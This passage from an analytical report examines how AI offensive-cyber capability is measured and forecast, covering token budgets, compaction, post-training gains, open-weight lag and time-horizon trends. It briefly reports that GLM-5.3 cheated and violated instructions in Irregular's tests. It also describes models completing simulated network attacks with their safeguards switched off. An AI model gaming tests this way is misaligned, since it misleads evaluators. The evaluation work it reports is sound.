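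Compaction lets a single agent keep working by replacing the older parts of its run with a summary. In AISI's tests, McFadyen and colleagues triggered it when the context exceeded 130,000 tokens, about 65% of the smallest context window among the models they tested. According to *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026), compaction typically removes 90–99% of the tokens, and what remains can vary from run to run. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) notes that OpenAI's Codex warns users that repeated compaction can make the model less accurate.

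Salle and colleagues measured this loss on three long tests of programming and research, none of them in security. Scores for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did not differ measurably across compaction thresholds from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. GPT-5.3-Codex, which has a smaller context window, scored 0.38 out of 1 on a test of reproducing research papers with the lowest threshold, and about 0.60 with thresholds of 260,000 or more. That test used only three papers, with two runs for each setting. AISI's threshold is lower than any that Salle and colleagues tried, and AISI has not published a comparison that isolates the effect of compaction.

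The agents coped well partly because their work was saved in files they could reread. Instructions that appeared only in the conversation were easier to lose. On one test, the first summary omitted about one of the task's three rules on average, and by the tenth about two were missing. In a search for vulnerabilities, the source code stays on disk, but the agent's reasons for rejecting an idea may exist only in the conversation. After compaction, the agent may test the same idea again unless it has kept notes.

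Other methods of shortening the context also have drawbacks. *CliffCompaction* (2026) uses fixed rules to trim tool calls and their output, because losses accumulate when a model summarizes its own earlier summaries. In the tests by Salle and colleagues, no alternative consistently beat an ordinary summary. Removing the model's earlier reasoning before summarizing lowered GPT-5.4's score on the research papers from 0.59 to 0.43 but did not lower Claude Opus 4.6's score.

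### The cost of reading the context again

A long context also uses up the token budget, because a language model does not remember earlier turns by itself. The scaffold normally sends the whole conversation again each time. If every turn adds d tokens, the model reads d tokens on the first turn, 2d on the second and nd on turn n. The total is

input tokens = d + 2d + … + nd = d n(n + 1) / 2

A conversation with 200 turns of 1,000 tokens each contains only 200,000 tokens, but the total input across all turns is about 20 million because each turn's input includes the earlier turns. Code supplied at the start is also included every time, so Heelan's 100,000-token input would add another 20 million.

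Doubling the number of turns roughly quadruples the total number of tokens, so a token budget ten times as large allows only about 3.2 times as many turns. This affects the roughly log-linear gains from larger token budgets, because if success rises by a fixed amount with each doubling of turns, it rises by only about half that amount with each doubling of tokens.

Compaction slows this growth. If a scaffold replaces the context with a 5,000-token summary whenever the context reaches 130,000 tokens, the 200 turns use about 11.5 million tokens instead of 20 million. A budget of 50 million tokens, AISI's limit for its capture-the-flag tasks, would last about 740 turns instead of 315. Because input tokens count towards this limit, an agent can use much of its budget on text it has already read.

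Caching lowers the price of repeated text but not the number of tokens. The company running the model stores the results of processing earlier text and can charge less when the same text is sent again. For example, if ordinary input costs $1 per million tokens, the price that Lira and colleagues list for Claude Haiku 4.5, and cached input costs a tenth as much, the input for the 200-turn run would cost about $2.20 instead of $20.10. Long sessions still cost more and run more slowly, since the stored results take up a lot of memory. A forecaster who converts token budgets into dollars has to know how much of the input came from the cache, because ignoring caching in this example would overstate the input cost ninefold.

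## Training compute, post-training and the lag of open-weight models

Token budgets, repeated runs and context length affect how much a user gets out of a finished model, but training determines what the model can do. Developers can improve a model in three main ways. They can use more computation for pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text and code. They can use more for reinforcement learning afterwards, in which the model attempts tasks and training reinforces whatever led to success. They can also have the model practice security tasks in particular. The last two are forms of post-training, which starts from an existing model and can therefore produce a stronger one without a new pretraining run.

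Little public evidence separates these effects, because a new model usually differs from its predecessor in several ways at once. GLM-5, from the Chinese company Z.ai, is typical. In *GLM-5*, Zeng, Lv and colleagues (2026) describe pretraining on 27 trillion tokens, a middle stage that extended the context window from 4,000 to 200,000 tokens, and then post-training. BestHub's *How GLM-5 Advances AI with Bigger Scale, Sparse Attention, and Agent Capabilities* reports that the model scored 43.2% on CyberGym, up from 23.5% for GLM-4.7. On SWE-bench Verified, a standard programming test, the score rose only from 73.8% to 77.8%. Z.ai had made the model larger and changed its post-training, so the scores don't show which change helped.

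Developers can use the same pretraining compute to train a larger model or to train on more text. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that training data per active parameter (a parameter the model uses for a given token) has grown 3.1-fold per year in open-weight models since 2022. Anthropic says it did not explicitly train Mythos Preview for security work, while OpenAI trained GPT-6 Cyber specifically for it, but the two models differ in too many other ways for a comparison to show how much security-specific post-training helps.

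### From GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3

The closest thing to a controlled comparison is between two later Z.ai models, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, and GLM-5.3, announced two months later. According to Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, both use the same base model and "every gain comes from post-training." The table shows some of Z.ai's published scores. The last three tests measure programming and command-line work.

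| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Odds of success multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 77.2% | 84.5% | 1.6 |
| ExploitBench | 24.4% | 54.4% | 3.7 |
| ExploitGym, 2 hours | 29 of 869 | 105 of 869 | 4.0 |
| ExploitGym, 6 hours | 39 of 869 | 130 of 869 | 3.7 |
| DeepSWE | 46.2% | 66.9% | 2.4 |
| Terminal Bench 2.1 | 81.0% | 88.2% | 1.8 |
| Terminal Bench 3.0 | 4.6% | 28.3% | 8.2 |

The last column compares odds, the number of successes per failure, because a model that starts at 77% has less room to gain percentage points than one that starts at 24%. This is only a rough guide for ExploitBench, which averages partial scores. The odds rose much more on the exploitation tests than on CyberGym, which requires only a crash. Even if the highest possible CyberGym score is 95%, as Epoch AI assumes, the odds there rose by a factor of only 1.9, so the ceiling explains little of the difference. The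 largest gain was on Terminal Bench 3.0, so fast improvement was not unique to exploitation.

If Z.ai's account is right, two months of post-training more than doubled a model's exploitation scores. A forecaster who watched only for new pretraining runs would have missed this improvement.

The comparison does not separate the effects of general reinforcement learning from those of security practice. Z.ai calls the security gains "emergent" and writes that they came faster than it expected as it scaled up post-training. But Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that the company specifically trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities by having it practice cyber tasks in controlled environments. The model card does not give the amount of computation or the share used for security tasks. If the practice tasks resembled the benchmarks, the scores may have risen more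 than the model's ability to find vulnerabilities in unfamiliar software.

Z.ai describes its settings for GLM-5.3 in detail but not those for GLM-5.2, so the two models may also have had different scaffolds or budgets. Outside results suggest that this matters little for ExploitBench, on which Z.ai reports 24.4% for GLM-5.2 and 32.2% for Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) measured 21.4% for GLM-5.2 in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), and a joint assessment by UK AISI and CAISI (2026) gives 24% for GLM-5.2 and 32% for Kimi K3. These differences of up to three points are small compared with the 30-point gain.

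Some outside evidence also supports the size of the gain. Japan's AI Safety Institute found GLM-5.3 more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing exploits, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

Some of the ability may have come from other companies' training. Distillation means training a model on another model's outputs. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at Graphistry suggested GLM-5.2 may be an illegal distillation of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Z.ai did not respond to Axios, and the suggestion remains unproven. If GLM-5.3 also learned from newer closed models, its gains would partly reflect the compute used to train those models, and another developer could not expect the same result from its own post-training alone.

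Cheating is a further concern. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes tests by Irregular in which the model violated instructions. Z.ai says it removed the history of each program's code from CyberGym and limited internet access to a few essential sites, which blocks the easiest ways to look up an answer. It does not report reviewing the transcripts.

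### Coding skill and security skill

Forecasters could use the much larger body of coding results to predict security skill if it followed general coding skill. Z.ai's published scores for eight models allow a rough test. Across all eight, the correlation between DeepSWE and CyberGym is 0.82, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. The correlation between DeepSWE and the six-hour ExploitGym results, which cover seven of the models, is 0.76. Much of that correlation comes from two closed models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which lead on both coding and exploitation. Without them, it falls to 0.57, and five models are too few to estimate it well.

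Kimi K3 is the clearest exception. It scored 67.5% on DeepSWE, slightly above GLM-5.3's 66.9%, but solved only 36 ExploitGym tasks in two hours, while GLM-5.3 solved 105. Part of this difference comes from speed. Z.ai converted its time limits using 115 tokens per second for GLM-5.3 and 40 for Kimi K3, so two hours allow GLM-5.3 about 828,000 tokens and Kimi K3 288,000. In six hours, Kimi K3 could produce 864,000 tokens, and it solved 70 tasks. With similar numbers of tokens, GLM-5.3 solved 1.5 times as many tasks as Kimi K3, down from 2.9 times as many with equal time. The remaining gap may reflect GLM-5.3's security practice.

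CAISI's results include a similar pair, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. On PortBench, a private test of translating programs into other programming languages, Mythos Preview scored 80.1% and GPT-5.5 scored 78.0%. GPT-5.5 did slightly better on a set of difficult capture-the-flag tasks (70.5% to 65.6%) but much worse on ExploitBench (40.7% to 57.2%). CAISI rates the security ability of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, as similar to that of the closed model Claude Opus 4.6, but found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker on a private software engineering test.

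General coding progress therefore seems a reasonable guide to whether a generation of models will improve at security, but it is poor at predicting how those models will rank against each other. As noze's *GLM-5.3* notes, neither CyberGym nor ExploitGym measures how well a model finds vulnerabilities.

### What a lag of several months means

Anyone can download open-weight models such as Z.ai's GLM, whereas users can reach closed models such as Claude and GPT only through services their developers control. Researchers usually express the gap between the two groups as a lag, meaning how long ago the best closed model was as capable as the best open-weight model is now.

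Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculates a lag from an index of general ability. For each open-weight model, he counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first scored at least as high to when the open model's weights became public. Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, 2026, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level. The lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears, so by December 3 it was 93 days. If such models arrived every three months, each two months behind at release, the lag would range from two to five months and average three and a half.

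A lag is also a poor measure of the difference in ability. Suppose the best closed model scores 40 in February, and a new one scores 80 in April. Open-weight models that score 41 and 79 in August both lag by four months, because the April model was the first closed model to reach either score. A lag is easier to interpret when progress is steady. If the time horizon of the best closed models doubles every d months, an open-weight model L months behind has 2^(−L/d) times their horizon. AgentLab's *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* gives 5.7 months for both GLM-5's lag and the recent doubling time, so GLM-5's horizon would be half that of the best closed models.

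### Comparing the estimates

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) compares models on short security tasks and on its cyber ranges. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the best closed models of four months earlier. This held at all four difficulty levels. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

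GLM-5.2 was further behind on the 32-step attack on a corporate network. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled at about the point Opus 4.5 had reached almost seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro fell short even of Claude Sonnet 4.5. AISI treats results on cyber ranges like this one as weaker evidence because it has far fewer ranges than short tasks. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because the model lacks the skill for the next step or because it can't sustain a long plan.

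AISI combines the two kinds of test and puts the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. The older figure comes from internal tests that AISI has not published in detail. CAISI evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from November 2025, and found only a modest improvement over DeepSeek V3.1, particularly in security and mathematics. This also points to slow progress at that time.

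CAISI likewise rates GLM-5.2's security ability as equal to that of Opus 4.6, a lag of four months. It fits an index like Epoch AI's, but with the same slope for every task. The data come from ExploitBench, CAISI's capture-the-flag tasks and older results from Cybench and CVE-Bench. The agreement with AISI is encouraging because the token limits differ. CAISI allows 1 million "weighted" tokens on the capture-the-flag tasks and counts text the model rereads at 2% of its length. A long run can therefore exceed AISI's limit of 2.5 million tokens and still be within CAISI's.

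In October, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) placed GLM-5.3 level with the closed frontier of six to seven months earlier on Epoch AI's Cyber-ECI. The table lists these estimates alongside three for general ability, including one from *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026).

| Estimate | Open-weight model | What the tests measure | Lag |
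|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Short security tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Long attack on a simulated network | Almost 7 months |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Exploitation and security puzzles | 4 months |
| Lee and Barry, October | GLM-5.3 | Security, mostly exploitation | 6–7 months |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 | General ability | 6 months |
| Edwards and Emberson, May | Best models since January | General ability | 4 months on average |
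| Raschka, December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General ability | 2 months at release |

Part of the difference between the estimates may come from the dates used, so it does not show that the security lag grew between July and October. Six to seven months before mid-October is mid-March to mid-April, around the announcement of Mythos Preview. Six to seven months before GLM-5.3's announcement is January or February, around the release of Opus 4.6. If the lag is counted back from October, GLM-5.3 was only four to five months behind when it came out, which is within AISI's range. Closed models' abilities also jumped in April, which left open-weight models with much more to catch up on, and AISI warned in July that its estimate was not a prediction of whether they would make the same jump.

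The lag depends at least as much on the type of task. GLM-5.3 shows no lag on CyberGym, where its 84.5% is higher than any closed model's score in Z.ai's comparison, but that test is close to saturated, with all eight models between 77% and 85%. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4%, close to the 57.2% that CAISI measured for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced four months earlier. On ExploitGym with two hours per task, GLM-5.3 solved 12.1% and Mythos Preview 17.5%, so the lag there is longer than four months.

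AISI's and CAISI's figures for GLM-5.2 and Epoch AI's for GLM-5.3 are therefore compatible. They suggest that open-weight models trail closed ones by about four months on short tasks and by more on difficult exploits and long attacks. The lag in finding vulnerabilities is unknown, because nobody has published results for a series of open and closed models on an unsaturated test that gives no hints.

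It is also unclear whether open-weight models are further behind in security than in general ability. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was four months behind the frontier in security and six months behind in general ability, while Epoch AI's two estimates suggest a larger lag in security. The estimates cover different models and dates. In CAISI's comparison, no new closed model took the lead in security between February and April, which limits how precisely CAISI can estimate a model's lag.

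### Kimi K3 and long attacks

AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together in July 2026. On ExploitBench it scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, but it never reached the top of the scale. The most capable closed models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* raises distillation as a possible reason for the gap. Distillation could have this effect if closed models refuse to write exploits for ordinary customers, because their outputs would then contain few examples to learn from.

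Kimi K3 did better on the corporate range. With 100 million tokens, it reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading US models. One of its ten attempts completed all 32 steps. No model had done that in AISI's tests up to February 2026, and Mythos Preview, announced in April, did it in 6 of 10 attempts. Kimi K3's first complete attack came only about three months after Mythos Preview's, but its average progress was still far lower. A forecast of the earliest success will therefore give a shorter lag than a forecast of reliable success.

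UK AISI and CAISI call these results preliminary. The estimate of Kimi K3's overall security ability is based on ExploitBench alone and has a wide margin of error. The range's designers also built in a path to the goal. GLM-5.3 later showed similarly uneven ability on long attacks. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of Irregular's 13 multi-stage scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model.

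### What a run costs

Open-weight models can make up for some of their lag with lower prices. AISI calculated the cost of a 100-million-token run on its corporate range and the average cost of short tasks that both models in a pair solved on every attempt.

| Model | 100-million-token range run | Short task, in a pair with similar ability |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $85 | $15.17 |
| GLM-5.2 | $46 | $6.12 |
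| Claude Opus 4.5 | $85 | $12.50 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | $1.19 | $0.28 |

At each developer's advertised prices, the $85 that pays for 100 million tokens with Opus 4.6 would buy about 185 million with GLM-5.2 and 7.1 billion with DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI ran the open-weight models through other providers, so its actual costs may have differed. The short-task costs also leave out every task that either model sometimes failed.

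In AISI's example of log-linear scaling, each doubling of the token budget added about 5.4 percentage points. At that rate, GLM-5.2's lower price would add about 5 points for the same money. DeepSeek V4-Pro's price allows 6.2 more doublings, which would add about 33 points. The second figure is almost certainly too high, because DeepSeek V4-Pro made less progress on the range than Sonnet 4.5, and a model that is stuck on a step it can't do gains nothing from more tokens.

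Low prices matter more when success is possible but rare. Kimi K3 completed the range in one attempt out of ten. If its true chance is 10%, it would need 29 attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success. At GLM-5.2's price of $46 per attempt, that would cost about $1,330, or $133 if prices fell tenfold, as Irregular thinks possible within a year. Both figures are rough because they rest on a single success. For comparison, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* that using the open-weight model GLM-5.3 to turn a Firefox release's security fixes into a working exploit already costs roughly $1,000.

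Spending more per task can also offset a lag. AgentLab reports that letting GPT-5.3-Codex retry the tasks it had failed, with 10 million tokens for each, raised its 50% time horizon from 3.1 hours to 10.5 hours. This more than threefold gain exceeds the factor of two by which GLM-5 trailed. The comparison overstates the effect of the larger budget, because retrying only the failures also gives the model a second chance to succeed by luck. Still, it suggests that someone with an older model may match someone with a newer one by spending more, on tasks within reach of both models.

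Running an open-weight model costs money, even though downloading it is free. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters, which take up about 750 gigabytes of memory at one byte each. That is more than a single AI chip holds, so anyone who wants to run the model privately has to rent or own a server with several chips. The cost per run falls only if the server stays busy, so advertised token prices are a better guide to what a small group can afford than to the cost of a few private searches.

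## How fast capability has grown over time

A lag of four to seven months leaves an open-weight model further behind when closed models are improving quickly. Researchers usually express the speed of improvement as a doubling time, the number of months the best models' time horizon takes to double on a fitted trend. If the doubling time is d months, the horizon grows by a factor of 2^(12/d) per year. That factor is 2.8 for a doubling time of eight months, 4.3 for 5.7 months and 5.9 for 4.7 months.

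Peters (2025), a software engineer, fitted such a trend to security tasks as a hobby project in June 2025. He then founded Lyptus Research, which repeated the study with better data in 2026. *Import AI 452* (Clark, 2026) quotes Lyptus's two estimates, one for models since 2019 and one for models since 2024. AISI has published two estimates from its own security tasks and, as a check, calculated a third from METR's software engineering results.

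| Estimate | Tasks | Limit per attempt | Reliability | Models | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peters, June 2025 | 552 terminal commands and security puzzles | 15 or 25 tool calls on puzzles | 50% | 2019 to June 2025 | About 5 months | 5.3× |
| Lyptus, 2026 | 291 security tasks | 2 million tokens | 50% | 2019 to early 2026 | 9.8 months | 2.3× |
| Lyptus, 2026 | The same 291 tasks | 2 million tokens | 50% | 2024 to early 2026 | 5.7 months | 4.3× |
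| AISI, November 2025 | AISI's short security tasks | Not stated | 50% and 80% | Up to November 2025 | 8 months | 2.8× |
| AISI, February 2026 | AISI's short security tasks | 2.5 million tokens | 80% | Late 2024 to February 2026 | 4.7 months | 5.9× |
| METR's data, fitted by AISI | Software engineering | METR's own limits | 80% | Since late 2024, without Mythos Preview | 4.2 months | 7.2× |

The security tasks behind these figures mix finding flaws with exploiting them, and some involve neither, such as writing a single terminal command. None of the figures is therefore a doubling time for vulnerability discovery. The closest thing to a discovery trend is OpenAI's series of zero-day results on CVE-Bench. In a follow-up post, Peters notes that the score rose from 40% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 80% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. GPT-5.3-Codex reached 90% in February 2026, so the odds of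 success rose 13.5-fold in six months, though the benchmark's scoring faults make the true gain uncertain.

### Why Peters and Lyptus disagree about the years since 2019

Peters gave each model one attempt at each task from five benchmarks. The tasks took a person anywhere from half a second to 25 hours. The best models of June 2025 had a 50% horizon of 6 minutes, and in the fitted trend the horizon doubled about every five months.

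This result is close to the later estimates for recent models, but the agreement is partly luck. The trend starts with GPT-2 in November 2019, 67 months earlier. Counting back 13.4 doublings from 6 minutes gives GPT-2 a horizon of about 0.03 seconds, far below the shortest task in the study. GPT-2 and GPT-3 could only continue a text, so Peters assumed they would fail every puzzle and tested them only on the terminal commands. Lyptus put GPT-2's horizon at about 30 seconds, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Because its trend starts so much higher, Lyptus finds a doubling time of 9.8 months over nearly the same period.

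Lyptus also changed the estimates of how long the tasks take humans. Peters had estimated most of these times with help from an AI model, while Lyptus had ten security professionals calibrate its estimates. The new times are much longer. In the original study, the hardest beginner puzzles took 10 minutes and the hardest tasks in one set of terminal commands took 4 minutes. AgentLab lists 41 and 18 minutes for the same two benchmarks in the Lyptus study. Some of the difference may come from the selection of tasks, but longer human times raise every model's horizon.

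This helps explain why the two studies give such different horizons. GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6, both from February 2026, have horizons of 3.1 and 3.2 hours in the Lyptus study, about 31 times the 6 minutes that Peters measured eight months earlier. If the two studies used the same scale, the horizon would have doubled every 1.6 months. Neither study supports a pace close to that, so forecasters should not combine horizons from different studies into one trend.

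The token budget matters almost as much. When GPT-5.3-Codex retried its failed tasks with 10 million tokens instead of 2 million, its horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. That is 1.8 doublings, or ten months of progress at Lyptus's recent pace. The longest task in AgentLab's list is 6.8 hours, however, so the 10.5-hour figure relies on extrapolating the fitted curve beyond the data.

Peters seems to accept this criticism. In Lyptus Research's funding request, *An early-stage AI safety research group based in Sydney, Australia*, Peters writes that the tasks "would certainly be saturated at higher token budgets" and that the acceleration came as a surprise. Peters adds that models' absolute ability can be overstated, because breaking into an organization with an active security team is very different from solving isolated tasks.

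### AISI's estimates and the check against software tasks

AISI's estimate of the horizon's doubling time fell from 8 months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026. Progress probably did speed up, but three months of new models can hardly explain the whole change. If both estimates described growth since November 2024, the horizon would have doubled 1.5 times by November 2025 and 3.2 times by February 2026, which would mean 1.7 doublings in the last three months.

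The two estimates more likely differ because they start at different dates. AISI begins the February trend in late 2024, when companies released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. An earlier start would include a period of slower growth. The two Lyptus estimates show how large this effect can be, because they use the same tasks and differ only in the first year they include.

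AISI also tested how much the 4.7-month figure depends on any one model. Leaving out one model at a time gave doubling times between 4.1 and 5.0 months, or 7.6-fold to 5.3-fold growth per year. That range is fairly narrow, but the true uncertainty is wider because the test does not cover errors in the human times or the chance that different long tasks would give a different result.

Using METR's software engineering data for models from OpenAI's o1-preview onward, AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months, which is some evidence that the fast pace is not limited to AISI's puzzles. However, the two estimates are not fully independent, because they cover many of the same models and convert success rates into horizons in much the same way.

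METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR's human times are probably too long, because the people it timed knew less about each task than someone who does that work every day. As with AISI's times, if they were all too long by the same factor, the doubling time would not change.

AISI's November estimate of the doubling time was 8 months at both 50% and 80% reliability, but the two figures may not be independent evidence. METR (2026) warns that its own 50% and 80% horizons are not independent, because both come from the same two-parameter curve fitted to a model's data. METR also cautions that doubling the horizon does not double the amount of work a model can take over. A model may need help half as often but take more of an expert's time on each occasion, because its failures become more complicated.

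### The jump in April 2026

In April 2026 AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and both were well above the 4.7-month trend. AISI later said they showed some of the largest jumps in cyber ability since it began testing. Both models solved nearly all of the longest tasks, so it is hard to tell how far above the trend they were.

AISI put the 80% horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, at 16 minutes. If horizons had doubled every 4.7 months from there, the best model of April 2026 would have reached about 40 minutes. AISI's July analysis, whose newest models date from April, gives roughly 2 hours with the same token limit. That is three times the predicted length, which by this rough calculation is about seven months ahead of the trend. The lead could be shorter or longer, since Sonnet 4.5 may not have been exactly on the trend and the two horizons come from separate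 analyses.

Epoch AI reached a similar result with a different method. On its Cyber-ECI, Mythos Preview was 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), meaning it reached in April a level that the trend would have reached in November. GPT-5.5 was 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months). Both intervals exclude zero, so both models were very probably ahead, but the size of the lead is uncertain. For Mythos Preview, at a doubling time of 4.7 months, a 3-month lead would mean a horizon 1.6 times as long as expected, and a 13-month lead would mean one 6.8 times as long.

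Much of Mythos Preview's lead on the index comes from ExploitGym, ExploitBench, AISI's cyber ranges and Anthropic's SCONE-Bench. SCONE-Bench contains 405 programs that hold or move money on the Ethereum blockchain, all of which attackers exploited between 2020 and 2025. The model gets only the code, so it has to find the flaw before it can exploit it. Mythos Preview succeeded on every program tested. This is some evidence that it can find flaws, but the attacks were public and could have been in its training data.

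### Two versions of Mythos Preview

Some early comparisons understated the April jump because they used an older version of the model. Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training, and evaluators may receive one before training is complete. AISI first tested an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview and later received a newer one. According to Epoch AI, the newer, stronger version is the one Anthropic gave its partners on April 7.

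The early checkpoint performed about as well as GPT-5.5. It scored 68.6% on AISI's expert-level puzzles, against 71.4% for GPT-5.5, a difference well within the margins of error that monkfrom.earth reproduces. The checkpoint completed AISI's 32-step attack on a corporate network in 3 of 10 attempts. GPT-5.5 completed it in 2 according to the first reports and in 3 according to AISI's later account.

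The newer checkpoint completed the corporate attack in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 of 10 for the older one. It was also the first model to complete the attack on an industrial control system, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The improvement on the corporate attack is weak evidence by itself, because with ten attempts each, two equally able checkpoints would differ by at least this much more than a third of the time. Epoch AI's conclusion that the newer version was much stronger is better supported because it draws on several benchmarks.

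If the early checkpoint matched GPT-5.5, it was about 3 months ahead of the trend, and the newer one was about 7 months ahead. The last stage of development would then have added about as much capability as 4 months of ordinary progress. The intervals are too wide to take this number literally, but a forecaster who dates models only by their names and announcements would miss the change.

How quickly competitors seem to catch up also depends on which version of a model they are compared with. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reports that Anthropic had expected other companies to need 6 to 18 months to release a model with similar cyber abilities. Within a month, GPT-5.5 matched the early checkpoint of Mythos, which seemed to disprove this forecast, but it was still well behind the released version at developing exploits.

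### A larger token budget makes the trend steeper

In July 2026 AISI showed that the measured rate of progress depends on how many tokens the models may use. For models released over the previous year, the trend in the 80% horizon was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens per task than with 2.5 million.

A trend that is 60% steeper has 1.6 times as many doublings in the same period. In an invented example, if the horizon doubled every 4 months with the small budget, it would double every 2.5 months with the large one. Over a year, it would grow 8-fold with the small budget and 28-fold with the large one. The 60% does not apply to AISI's estimate of 4.7 months, because that estimate covers models since late 2024, a longer and earlier period.

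A larger token budget makes the trend steeper because newer models gain more from the extra tokens. For example, if the larger budget doubles an old model's horizon and multiplies a new one's by seven, the ratio of the new horizon to the old one is 3.5 times as large as it was with the small budget. If the larger budget tripled every model's horizon, the trend line would move up but its slope would stay the same.

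AISI found that raising the token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million increased the best models' 80% horizon about sevenfold, from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. For another recent model, the horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours.

These figures help estimate how a model's horizon, the length of task it can manage, grows with its token budget, which AISI's work on tokens and task length leaves open. If the horizon grows as the budget raised to some power, a sevenfold gain from 20 times the tokens implies an exponent of ln 7 / ln 20, or 0.65. The same calculation gives 0.60 for the other AISI model and 0.76 for the Lyptus result for GPT-5.3-Codex, although the second chance at failed tasks inflates the Lyptus figure. All three are close to 0.7, the lower end of the range AISI gives for its power law, which supports the reading that human time grows as a power of tokens. Multiplying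 the budget by ten would then lengthen the horizon four- to sixfold.

The 14-hour figure is less certain than the 2-hour one. AISI's longest task takes an expert 12 hours, so 14 hours is outside the range of the data. At the larger budget, the best models also succeed too often for an ordinary fit to produce an estimate, so the July analysis uses a penalized fit, which discourages extreme values. The penalty influences the result, and the 60% figure depends on the same fit.

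Extra time brought smaller gains in *CryptanalysisBench* (2026), which tests whether models can break encryption methods, including deliberately weakened ones. When Mythos 5 had sixteen hours per task instead of two, it solved 47 of the 49 tasks in the first tier, up from 42, and broke 75 different algorithms in the second, up from 61. The paper concludes that the extra time let the model build and run its attacks but gave it no new cryptanalytic ability. Many of the tasks it still failed required more computation than any practical budget would allow. Results like these suggest that larger budgets steepen the trend most on tasks where models run out of tokens while they still have promising ideas to try.

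### From Mythos 5 to GPT-6 Astra

Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June 2026, two months after announcing Mythos Preview, and called it only modestly better at cyber tasks. On CyScenarioBench, a set of attacks that the testing company Irregular built to resemble real operations, Mythos 5 completed 36.7% of its runs, compared with 29.2% for Mythos Preview and 16.6% for Claude Opus 4.8. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* reports that GPT-5.2-Codex, a model from 2025, completed none of the scenarios, despite doing well on separate security skills.

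Tests that count only complete attacks can make steady progress look sudden, which may be partly why the rise from zero to more than a third looks abrupt. Suppose an attack has 32 steps and a model has the same independent chance of succeeding at each. If that chance is 90%, the model completes the whole attack in 3% of attempts. This rises to 19% of attempts if the chance is 95%, and 52% if it is 98%. This effect can't explain all of Mythos Preview's lead on Epoch AI's Cyber-ECI, because that index gives partial credit for steps on AISI's ranges and for intermediate capabilities on ExploitBench.

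The same caution applies to the most striking result of late 2026, which came from a harder AISI range called Zero Energy. This range has stronger security controls than AISI's corporate range and no deliberately planted route to the goal. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both of these OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, without human help. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. AISI ran these tests with the models' cyber safeguards switched off.

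The models found ways through the network that its designers had not intended, which is closer to discovery than to following a prepared path. AISI calls this a rapid advance since April. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) makes a stronger claim in the title of its response, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). The range can't show how large the step was, because GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded and GPT-6 Astra always did. The difference in ability between them could be moderate or enormous. AISI plans to test models from other companies, and some of their results may fall between these two.

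OpenAI's risk levels are of little help in dating these advances. OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as its first model with High capability in cybersecurity, one level below Critical, but wrote at the time that it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the High threshold. A company applies a precautionary label when it can no longer rule an ability out, which may be well before the model has it. Success on one simulated network also does not establish that GPT-6 Astra has reached Critical.

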